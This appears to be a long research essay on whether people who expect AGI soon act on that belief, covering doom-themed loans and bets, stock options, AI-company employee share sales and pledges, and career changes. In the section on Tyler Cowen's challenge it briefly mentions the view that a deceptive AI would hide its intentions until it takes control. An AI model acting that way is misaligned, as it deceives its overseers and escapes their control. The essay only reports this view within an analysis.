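The terms don't state Yudkowsky's own probability, but they do give another motive for the bet. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky, who strongly prefers that the world survive, wanted to use that record by having Caplan bet on survival. A half-joking bet of $100 is weak evidence that Yudkowsky put the chance above 35%.

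Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has borrowed much more. Vasco Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI as part of a bet with him (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice in January 2028.

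Grilo counts the bet as lasting 3.67 years, which makes the interest rate almost 21% a year above inflation. At the same 2% discount rate, Colbourn needs more than a 46% chance of never having to repay to expect a gain. He told Grilo that AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Grilo puts Colbourn's median date for extinction a little after January 2028, which implies a chance of just under 50% that extinction comes before the money is due. On those numbers, Colbourn could expect to gain a few hundred euros. Grilo didn't discount the repayment and calculated a small expected loss for Colbourn.

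So the bet roughly matches Colbourn's stated forecast, but he might have accepted it even if his forecast had been much lower. He expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double over the period if humanity survived. Someone who can double their money after inflation gains from borrowing on these terms even if the risk of extinction is zero.

Several commenters thought Colbourn had made a bad deal. If the world ends, nobody will collect an ordinary loan either, so a pessimist should look for the lowest interest rate. Colbourn could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but feared the rate might go above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed about €16,700 on €10,000, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. Crypto loans have other risks, including losing the collateral. But Colbourn said his major motivation was to signal how seriously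 he took the danger, which a private loan wouldn't have done.

Colbourn has made at least two more deals since. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes one in which bruce, a forum user, donated $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for two later payments from Colbourn, each owed only if more than a billion humans are alive on the payment date. In 2026, Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in a bet with the same doubling terms and 2030 deadline as the Yudkowsky bet.

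| Borrower and lender | Paid at once | Owed later, plus inflation | Real interest per year | Break-even chance of never repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | €10,000, to PauseAI | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 46% |
| Colbourn and bruce, 2025 | $5,000, to PauseAI US | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% | 38% by 2028, if the risk is spread evenly |
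| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | At least 19% | 46–47% |

Colbourn also offered similar terms on X for nearly a year and had one taker, for about $30. The five loans total roughly $16,000, nearly all of which went straight to campaigners. The two borrowers received less than $400 that they could have spent on themselves, so hardly any of the money could have gone to the kind of spending spree Caplan has in mind.

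### Why so few people borrow

Part of the explanation is that few people with short timelines are pessimistic enough for the loans on offer to make sense. Scott Alexander's June 2026 forecast gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. Even if both kinds of AI arrived at the same time and any attempt to eliminate humanity succeeded, the chance of extinction by 2034 would be about 10%, or 1.3% a year. With a 2% discount rate, someone who accepts these odds should refuse any loan with an interest rate more than about 3.4% above inflation. A low-rate mortgage might be below that limit, but a personal loan or a bet on Caplan's terms would not.

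The shortage of borrowers is therefore poor evidence against short timelines in general. It is better evidence about people who put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 50% or more, because even expensive loans should look like a good deal to them. They still have several possible reasons for not borrowing.

Some people who expect AGI soon can't get these loans. Colbourn has no stable income and had already failed to get a mortgage on a rental house he owns. After his bet with Grilo, private lenders were keen to lend to him (one offered up to six figures), but they wanted security. If he had to lock away $20,000 to guarantee repayment of a $10,000 loan, he would do better to spend $10,000 of his own money instead. Pledging the house would avoid this problem because he could keep it and rent it out, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable.

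Credit limits don't explain why people with steady salaries haven't borrowed, since many of them could get a mortgage or personal loan without telling the bank anything about AI. Caplan also wrote in 2026 that only Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him before Colbourn did. But Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan and failed, so there may be a few more willing borrowers than Caplan's experience suggests.

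Fear of being wrong is a better reason not to borrow. If the forecast fails, the debt comes due when money still matters, and losing $20,000 then could hurt more than having an extra $10,000 helped earlier. The danger is greatest if AI has also taken the borrower's job. A sceptic can fairly reply that this is a reason to borrow less rather than not at all. If a loan is a good deal on average, a cautious person should still want a small one, unless it is so small that the paperwork costs more than the loan is worth.

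The effort of writing terms matters for bets as small as Yudkowsky's. If he had put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 60%, his expected gain would have been about $38, hardly enough to justify the several clauses the two men wrote to define extinction. But larger bets are possible, since Colbourn has offered to go as high as $250,000. He estimated that he would probably be worth at least $500,000 in 2027, and his recorded loans come to about 3% of that.

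A pessimist may also have little use for more spending. Someone who likes their work and friends might not know what to do with an extra $50,000 before 2030, and might not enjoy a holiday while expecting everyone to die. But anyone who thinks AI safety work is urgent and short of money could borrow to donate to it, as Colbourn did with his largest loans. He thought $10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $20,000 would in 2028. People with good credit who say the same about their own causes have less excuse for not borrowing.

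One commenter argued that nobody should lend to someone who was nearly certain of doom, because that person would have little reason to keep money for repayment. Colbourn answered that he valued his public reputation more than the sums involved, and the publicity was part of what he wanted. For most people, though, publicly saying that they had borrowed because they expected everyone to die soon would be embarrassing and might worry their bank. Concern for reputation can't explain a lack of private borrowing, but it could explain why nobody writes about borrowing privately, in which case there are more than two borrowers.

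Sceptics can also point to evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. They also cite a few papers which found that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, though they consider that evidence very limited. By the same reasoning, a firm belief in death by AI should change how much people save. But spending savings is much easier than finding a lender, and AIDS patients have far better evidence about their own prospects than anyone has about AI.

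### The challenge to show one's trades

In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen asks why people who predict disaster aren't betting against the stock market. He argues that even if everyone eventually dies, markets should fall first as the danger becomes clearer, so the pessimists could collect in time.

By August 2026 Cowen had made the challenge more specific. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out of the money" put options and keeping the rest of a portfolio in ordinary investments. A put option is the right to sell shares at a set price by a set date. If that price is well below today's, the option is cheap and pays only after a large fall. Cowen thinks the pessimists' failure to buy puts suggests that, deep down, they don't expect things to be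 so bad.

Cowen was replying to the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it would kill everyone. Chivers objected that betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second, which seems right for those two cases. Puts pay only in a third case, where AI does enough visible damage to crash the market but leaves people time to enjoy the proceeds. Cowen thinks many or most bad scenarios include such a stage, but someone can expect AGI soon, and even fear extinction, without agreeing.

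Many of the people Cowen argues with expect no warning before an AI takes control, because they think a deceptive AI would hide its intentions until then. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he finds it odd that they can see the danger now yet assume that growing evidence will never persuade other investors. One reply on the EA Forum was that investors who were persuaded might still not trade, because if they were right about extinction, they would be dead before they could collect. These investors would take time off and spend their savings instead.

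Chow and colleagues had already distinguished betting on rising interest rates from borrowing. Someone who refuses to make the bet because the end will be sudden must also believe that markets will be slow to see it coming. That argument doesn't explain a refusal to borrow, because a borrower already has the money and doesn't need anyone else to recognize the danger. A confident pessimist will therefore find it harder to justify not taking out a loan than not buying a put option.

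Cowen also dismisses the worry about timing, since an investor can keep buying short-term options instead of one that lasts ten years. But the cost adds up. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of an AI-driven crash in the next decade, equally likely in any year, and stops buying puts once it happens. On average, they will buy puts for nearly eight years. Leaving aside crashes with other causes, the payout has to be more than 15 times the annual cost for the plan to make money. Puts can pay that much in a severe crash, so Cowen's suggestion could work, but it is less simple than he makes it out to be. He adds that people who die suddenly won't have lowered their standard of living by buying puts out of savings. That is true only if they would otherwise have left the savings untouched, and the argument for borrowing implies they should have been spending them.

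Matthew Yglesias answered Cowen differently in his newsletter, Slow Boring, in September 2026. He wrote that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic about markets, and that he had done well by following their advice to buy Nvidia, the AI chip maker. He also knew people who recommended large purchases of out-of-the-money call options on index funds. These options pay only if the whole market rises a long way.

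Cowen doesn't accept shareholdings as evidence, because an investor who is completely wrong about AI can still expect a normal return on them. That is a fair objection to Nvidia shares, but not to the calls. An out-of-the-money call expires worthless if the boom doesn't come in time, so its buyer risks as much on a forecast as a buyer of puts does. However, Yglesias reports what these people advise and doesn't say what they bought.

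A bet agreed in August 2026 offers better evidence. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and another opponent. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within any one-year period through 2033. Nobody paid anything in advance or put money in escrow, so the bet depends on trust. The smallest stake, MacAskill's $10,000, was almost as large as the biggest end-of-the-world loan.

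At four-to-one odds, the bet suits anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%. The threshold is somewhat higher for people who expect money to matter less in a much richer world. The median Anthropic employee's survey answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030 alone, which would probably be enough to win. An employee who believes those answers should find the bet very attractive, even if they don't expect anyone to die.

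## How AI company employees hold, sell and give away their shares

Anthropic pays its employees partly in shares, so they have far more money depending on AI than the $60,000 that MacAskill's side staked on economic growth. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion share awards of other kinds. At $83, the price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, these were worth close to $250 billion, an average of more than $40 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The typical employee has much less, because early employees raise the average. One estimate puts about 600 of them above $100 million.

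Employees received their shares as pay, so the shares are good evidence of what they believe only once they are free to sell. For most of the past few years, they were not free to do so.

### When employees can sell

Shares given as pay usually vest over several years, meaning the employee earns them gradually by staying. A common schedule in Silicon Valley lasts four years and gives nothing to anyone who leaves in the first year. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, so its value depends on how far the share price exceeds that fixed price. At the listing price, the average Anthropic option was worth about $80. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions. US tax law counts the share's value as income when it arrives, and the employer often keeps back some of the shares to pay the tax.

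Even a vested share is hard to sell while the company is private, because there is no public market and the company can usually block a private sale. Companies organise tender offers, in which employees can sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. The company decides who can take part, how much each person can sell and how often it holds an offer. Many OpenAI employees could first sell in October 2025 because the company had made staff hold their shares for two years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*.

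After a company lists on the stock market, its employees normally still can't sell their shares until the end of a lock-up period they have agreed to. Other restrictions can also apply, including vesting and Rule 144, a US rule that limits sales by a company's insiders, according to model prospectus wording from the law firm Cooley. Someone who has held shares for five years may have had only one or two chances to sell them, each with a cap.

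### What a sale or a refusal can show

Most employees with permission to sell would have a good reason to do so, however much they believe in AI. A standard result in finance, which the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969, gives the fraction of their wealth that an investor should keep in one risky asset:

$$w = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the return the investor expects each year, $r$ is the interest rate on safe investments, $\sigma$ is the asset's volatility (how much its price swings in a year), and $\gamma$ is the same measure of caution as in the formula for retirement saving. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and volatility is 60%, which is high but plausible for a young technology company. An employee who expects the shares to beat safe investments by 20 percentage points a year, a very optimistic forecast, should keep about 28% of their wealth in them.

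Someone with $10 million in their employer's shares and $500,000 elsewhere has 95% of their wealth in one company. That makes sense only if they expect the shares to beat safe investments by about 68 percentage points a year. With the forecast of 20 points, they should sell about $7 million worth. Someone who sells a large part of their shares may therefore still be very confident in AI. If they sold only a fifth, they would still have more than three-quarters of their wealth in the company.

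The formula leaves out the employee's salary. If the AI boom fails, employees could lose their jobs and most of their savings at the same time, which is a reason to sell more. But if AI succeeds and takes over their work, as many Anthropic staff think it could by 2030, the shares would pay off just as their salaries stopped, which is a reason to hold.

Employees who plan to give away most of their money can also reasonably take more risk with it, and hold shares that an equally optimistic colleague with a family to house would sell. A person's tenth million improves their own life much less than the first did, but the tenth million they give to a good cause may do nearly as much good as the first.

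Someone who expects AGI soon might sell early because they fear extinction, or hold because they expect wages to fall. Employees might also hold for mundane reasons, such as a lower tax rate on shares held for longer. And a person can have faith in an AI company without expecting AGI, since selling a good coding assistant to every business in the world would be very profitable.

### Tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic

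The table lists the main tender offers that news outlets reported at the two companies from 2024 to early 2026.

| Company and date | Valuation of company | Amount permitted | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | At least $80 billion | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion ($210 a share) | $2 billion; up to $10 million per person | Not known; SoftBank agreed to buy $1.6 billion |
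| Anthropic, spring 2025 | $61.5 billion | 20% of a person's holding, up to $2 million | Not known |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $10.3 billion; up to $30 million per person | About $6.6 billion |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350 billion before new investment | $5 billion to $6 billion | Not known |

The New York Times reported the first of these, a sale led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, and The Information reported Anthropic's offer of spring 2025. Fortune (2024) reported the terms of the late 2024 sale. Current employees could each sell up to $10 million, but former employees were guaranteed only $2 million and might not be able to sell more if too many people took part. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of the $2 billion that staff were eligible to sell, so $400 million of shares might have had no buyer if everyone had sold as much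 as the rules allowed.

In October 2025 the shortage was of sellers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025) gives total sales of about $6.6 billion by current and former employees, citing a person familiar with the deal. The limit of $10.3 billion comes from CNBC, which reported in September that OpenAI had raised it from about $6 billion. Both figures rest on unnamed sources, but they come from established outlets and are consistent with each other. Staff sold

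$$\frac{6.6}{10.3} \approx 64\%$$

of what the company had authorised. CNBC reported in October that people inside OpenAI saw the low take-up as a vote of confidence in the company.

That reading is possible, but 64% is a poor measure of confidence because the $10.3 billion was a limit on the whole sale and had no fixed relation to how much stock the staff owned. Eligible people sold 13% of their holdings if they held $50 billion of shares, and 33% if they held $20 billion. OpenAI first considered a limit of $6 billion. If staff had wanted to sell the same $6.6 billion under that plan, they would have reached the limit, and the sale could have been read as a lack of confidence.

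More than 600 people took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion tender, selling about $11 million each on average. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. That page is a weak source, since it gives the valuation as $400 billion instead of $500 billion, but if its count is right, those 75 people sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. They may have wanted to sell more. The others sold about $8 million each on average, either because they preferred to hold or because they didn't have $30 million of eligible shares.

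The most informative employees would be those who could have sold shares but sold none. Nobody has reported how many there were, or asked sellers and non-sellers when they expected AGI.

In early February 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan to let some Anthropic employees cash out part of their equity. Later that month, TechBriefly (2026) put the offer at $5 billion to $6 billion, with the final total depending on how many employees took part. That total doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's staff held back from selling as OpenAI's did.

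Anyone who sold missed a large gain. Nine months later, the listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, roughly four times as much, although the gain per share was smaller because the company had issued new shares in the meantime. Selling doesn't show a lack of faith in AI, since the employee with $10 million in shares should have sold most of them even while expecting very high returns.

### Anthropic's stock-market listing

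Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and staff could sell some of theirs that day. An earlier filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), limited these first sales to 10% of the locked-up securities held by current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, says more simply that staff could sell 10% of their shares.

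In the final prospectus, the cap came to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the first day's closing price of $97.17, those shares were worth about $31 billion, nearly five times the value of what OpenAI's staff sold in October 2025. But an employee who sold every share they could would have kept 90% of their holding. The person with $10 million in shares and $500,000 elsewhere would have gone from having 95% of their wealth in the company to having 86%, before tax.

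| Date | Shares that may become sellable |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, from staff, directors and officers other than founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | About 1.7 billion |
| Later in 2027 | The rest, in stages |

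MarketWatch doesn't divide the later releases between staff and outside investors. They include non-voting Class N shares, held mainly by Anthropic's business partners, so the total doesn't show how many shares employees can sell or give away. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. For most holders, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days from the 18 November prospectus, until mid-May, but it can end sooner once Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results.

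The number of staff who used the early window is unknown. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but many of those trades must have been between people who had just bought in. Only directors, senior officers and very large shareholders have to report their sales publicly, on a US filing called Form 4, so the detailed evidence is limited to people whose finances are least like those of their colleagues.

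All seven co-founders sold shares in the offering itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each sold 3.38 million shares for about $280 million. The other five sold the same number, which brought the total to $1.96 billion. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on the final prospectus, adds that each founder kept between 239 million and 242 million shares. Each therefore sold about

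$$\frac{3.38}{3.38 + 240} \approx 1.4\%$$

of their holding.

The shares fell below $83 on 24 November, and the next day the technology site Futurism ran Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*. The article concedes that nobody can determine the founders' motives, but the timing in its headline is misleading, because the founders had agreed the sale before the listing, as the prospectus disclosed, and received the offer price whatever happened afterwards. 财联社's *Anthropic破发背后* (2026), another Chinese report, makes this point and gives the number of shares each Amodei sold, 3,378,378. At $74, the midpoint of the price range Anthropic first advertised, that many shares would have fetched almost exactly $250 million. The founders seem to have each settled on a round sum, which suggests they were deciding how much cash they wanted rather than judging where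 the share price or AI was heading.

The same filing shows that Anthropic withheld another 345,011 of Dario Amodei's shares, worth about $28.6 million, to pay income tax on restricted stock units that had vested. A tally of all the shares he disposed of that week would include these, so it would overstate how many he chose to sell or give away.

Founders often hold on to their shares to keep control, but this explains little of why Anthropic's founders keep theirs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters to a single special share, which the seven founders hold through a joint company. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder can stay in that company after parting with 98% of their ordinary shares. The founders could therefore sell or give away nearly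 all their ordinary shares and still help decide how the controlling votes are cast.

The founders can't yet sell more shares, because their lock-up lasts up to a year. Once Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, or after 180 days if that comes first, they may sell up to 29% of their restricted shares. For each founder that is about 70 million shares, 20 times as many as they sold in November and worth nearly $6 billion at the offer price. How much they sell then will be much better evidence of what they want than how much they sold at the listing.

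For ordinary staff, the best available evidence is what they told reporters. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that many employees put family homes, furniture and help for relatives ahead of luxury cars, and that some were looking into donations worth millions. A family home suits both someone planning for a few ordinary decades and someone who wants to enjoy the next four years, and these employees could presumably buy one without a mortgage. None of the plans Kanchwala mentions would be unusual for newly rich employees at a company with no connection to AI.

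### Promised gifts and completed ones

Few groups of employees have ever promised to give away as much as Anthropic's founders and staff, but most of the money hasn't moved. A donor can promise shares, then transfer them to a charitable vehicle, which eventually pays a charity that spends the money. Press reports sometimes treat these three stages as one.

Employees who give away shares often use a donor-advised fund, an account whose sponsor legally owns the assets while the donor recommends where they go. The donor gets the tax deduction on putting the shares in and can't take them back, but the fund doesn't have to pay out anything in a given year, so charities may wait years for the money. Particle.news claims that many OpenAI workers moved their remaining shares into such funds around the time of the October 2025 sale, for the tax benefits.

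Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out where each of Anthropic's promises stood a few days after the listing.

| Who is giving | Promised | Moved by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at $83 a share | No large transfer reported |
| Employees | About $23 billion, plus about $53 billion in company matching, at $95 a share | Total unknown; most shares still under lock-up |
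| Anthropic itself | 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 a share | 846.8 million shares, into a fund that Anthropic owns; no timetable for grants |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least binding. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, and the founders haven't decided on the amounts, dates or recipients. In October, Sataua calculated that the pledged 80% was worth about $79 billion at the latest private share price. A month later it was worth $112 billion because the share price had risen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on television that at least one founder would soon donate to a savings programme for children, but the comments Pollard reports don't include an amount.

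About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch's estimates of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in company matches imply an average match of about 2.3 to one, which would require roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock to come from longer-serving employees.

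Pledges of $23 billion are about 9% of the value of the options and awards that Cameron describes, at the same share price. The comparison is rough, because some employees also own shares outright and may already have moved some to charity. But it suggests that the staff as a whole have pledged a much smaller fraction of their equity than the founders have, though the staff's pledges are more binding.

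The matching also makes it hard to infer from the pledges when employees expect AGI. An employee on the better terms can send $400 to charity by giving up $100, so anyone who cares at all about charity has a strong reason to accept, whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2060. Giving shares instead of cash also lets the donor avoid capital gains tax.

A donor who expects AGI soon has to decide when their money will do the most good. If they expect their shares to triple by 2029, waiting is better unless a dollar does more than three times as much good now as it will then. Someone funding AI safety research might well think it does if they expect AGI in 2028, because the research has to be done before then. Greg Colbourn used this reasoning when he borrowed money for PauseAI. Someone who wants to support people who lose their jobs to AI could decide to wait, because most of those people still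 have jobs.

In Pollard's article, outsiders predict that AI donors will give quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks the sense of peril and promise around AI should make these donors feel more urgency. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects them to give sooner because they can see what AI is already doing. Nash isn't a neutral observer, since Daffy works with Anthropic and benefits when Anthropic's staff open accounts. No donor in the article says they are donating now because they expect AGI by a certain date.

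Dario Amodei gave a different reason for the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He worried about "wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that people who get rich from AI have a duty to respond. He also wrote that powerful AI, by which he meant AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. The shorter estimate would put its arrival between early 2027 and early 2028, and the founders' lock-up could last until November 2027.

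So a pledge with no date can be consistent with a short timeline, because inequality would be worst after AI had made its owners rich, and the money might do the most good then. But the pledge doesn't confirm that timeline. Pollard recounts that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were discussing which charitable causes could do the most good when they were doctoral students, long before either had a fortune. An unexplained delay in giving after the lock-up ends would be harder to reconcile with a belief that the next year or two will be decisive, particularly for a founder who wants to fund work on AI safety.

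### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo's decision to risk his OpenAI equity is more revealing, because he had stated his timeline beforehand and had a great deal to lose. He joined OpenAI in 2022, worked there on forecasting and governance, and is now at the AI Futures Project. In a discussion published on LessWrong in November 2023, he gave a median of about four years (around 2027) until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Ege Erdil gave a median of about 40 years in the same discussion.

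Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and wrote that he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The company gave him exit papers with a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise it. He says the papers and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife decided that he should keep the freedom to speak, and he told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and wouldn't sign.

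He later wrote on LessWrong that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times put the equity's value at about $1.7 million in June 2024. If both figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $300,000.

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the exit terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would fix its paperwork. He said he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he had expected to lose it when he refused the terms, so his decision is still evidence of what he was willing to give up.

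The usual reasons for holding or selling shares, such as diversifying, saving tax or buying a house, don't apply to him. He was willing to give up valuable shares only for the right to criticise. He was probably giving up more than $1.7 million, since OpenAI's valuation rose about sixfold between its tender offers in early 2024 and October 2025.

Kokotajlo's refusal fits his forecast, but the forecast alone wouldn't have led to it. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 to lower wages and enrich owners should have fought to keep the shares. But Kokotajlo told The New York Times in June 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. If money is useless in those cases, a forecaster with his odds should value the equity at about $500,000, less than a third of its price. And if the crucial decisions about AI were only three years away, the freedom to speak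 about them was most valuable during those years.

A person who expected AGI in 2060 might also have refused on principle, and not everyone who was concerned about AI refused. Jacob Hilton, another AI safety researcher, had left OpenAI about a year earlier. He wrote in May 2024 that he had signed the agreement only to avoid losing his vested equity.

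## Career changes, abandoned degrees and resignations

Kokotajlo gave up his job and what he thought was most of his family's money. People who expect AGI soon and want to influence it have reason to avoid long training and move quickly, so that they are in position before it arrives. Those who expect wages to collapse might instead take the best-paid job available. Because the same timeline can lead to such different jobs, a career change is weak evidence of when someone expects AGI, unless they explained the change at the time.

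### When training is still worth it

Suppose someone has $N$ years of work ahead and is thinking of spending the first $n$ of them in training. AGI has the same chance $h$ of arriving each year, and human work is worth nothing afterwards. Training breaks even if it multiplies the value of each later year's work by

$$m^* = \frac{1-e^{-hN}}{e^{-hn}-e^{-hN}}$$

The table applies this to someone deciding in 2026 with 40 years of work ahead.

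| Date by which they see a 50% chance of AGI | Increase needed from two more years of a degree | Increase needed from a six-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 18% |
| 2050 | 9% | 30% |
| 2033 | 22% | 84% |
| 2030 | 41% | 183% |

The 2033 row is close to what many people in the effective altruism community expect. In February 2026, 59 people who had attended a community event estimated when AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2033. For someone with that timeline, a doctorate would have to make their work nearly twice as valuable to be worthwhile.

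The case for abandoning a half-finished degree is weaker. Even with a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, two more years of study are worthwhile if they make a person's work 41% more valuable. Americans with a bachelor's degree earned about 50% more in 2024 than those who attended college without finishing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A student who already has a good job offer would probably gain less from finishing.

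The formula undervalues doctorates because it counts the training years as worthless. Doctoral students do research and usually receive a stipend during those years. People may also keep working for years after AGI if employers are slow to adopt it, which would give graduates longer to use the degree. But someone who thinks the last few years before AGI will decide humanity's future should value work in those years more highly, which strengthens the case for leaving.

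### Students who left Harvard and MIT

Forbes reported in August 2025 that fear of AGI was leading some Harvard and MIT students to drop out. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told the magazine she worried she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". She expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. According to Futurism, Blair now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return to MIT.

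Most MIT students who enrolled in 2023 will graduate in 2027, so Blair was worried about a catastrophe within about four years. Someone could decide to stop saving for a pension on a much longer timeline than that. She also went to work on the danger she had described, which fits her belief.

Adam Kaufman left Harvard in autumn 2024 for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might deceive people. He told Forbes that he was quite worried about the risks but also found the work really interesting. His brother, roommate and girlfriend had taken leave from Harvard for similar reasons, and all three were working at OpenAI.

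Forbes also interviewed Nikola Jurković, who had been active in Harvard's AI safety club and thought AGI was perhaps four years away. Jurković argued that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college uses up part of a short working life. Jurković had nonetheless graduated that May, which is consistent with the forecast because a student near the end of a degree saves little time by leaving.

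Four of these five cases, Adam Kaufman and three people close to him, come from one social circle. The fifth is Blair. Harvard and MIT together have about 11,500 undergraduates and admit roughly 2,750 a year. About 97% of each intake graduate within six years, and the remaining 80 or so don't, for various reasons. A handful of departures over AGI would be impossible to spot in those figures, and the six-year graduation rate for Blair's intake can't be known until 2029.

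The National Student Clearinghouse counted about 1% more US undergraduates in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, which rules out a mass departure. Harvard students on leave can usually come back, so they give up much less by taking leave for an AI job than by abandoning the degree for good. A student who sees only a modest chance of AGI by 2030 might reasonably take such a job for a year.

### The growth of AI safety work

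AI safety is still a small profession. In 2022 one researcher counted the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in technical work, such as studying what happens inside AI models, and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 the same researcher counted about 600 and 500. The total grew 40% a year, and policy work grew faster than technical work.

Some of the apparent growth came from finding organisations that the earlier count had missed. When the researcher reconstructed past years from the longer list, technical staff grew by 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. But the reconstruction assumed that each organisation had always had its present headcount, which overstates the field's past size and understates its growth. The true rate is probably between the two estimates. The headcounts are informed guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

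The count may miss some safety staff at the big AI companies, but there seem to be few of them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests from a rough staffing estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on a single transatlantic flight.

AI companies have grown much faster. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, an increase of nearly 80% a year. Far more of the people who moved into AI in those years went to build and sell it than to make it safe, and the same boom may have caused some of the growth in safety work.

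Applications to training programmes give a better idea of how many people want to move into AI safety. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a roughly three-month fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, reported that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25% (Kidd, 2025, *AI safety undervalues founders*). The discussion of Kidd's article gives MATS's acceptance rate as 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

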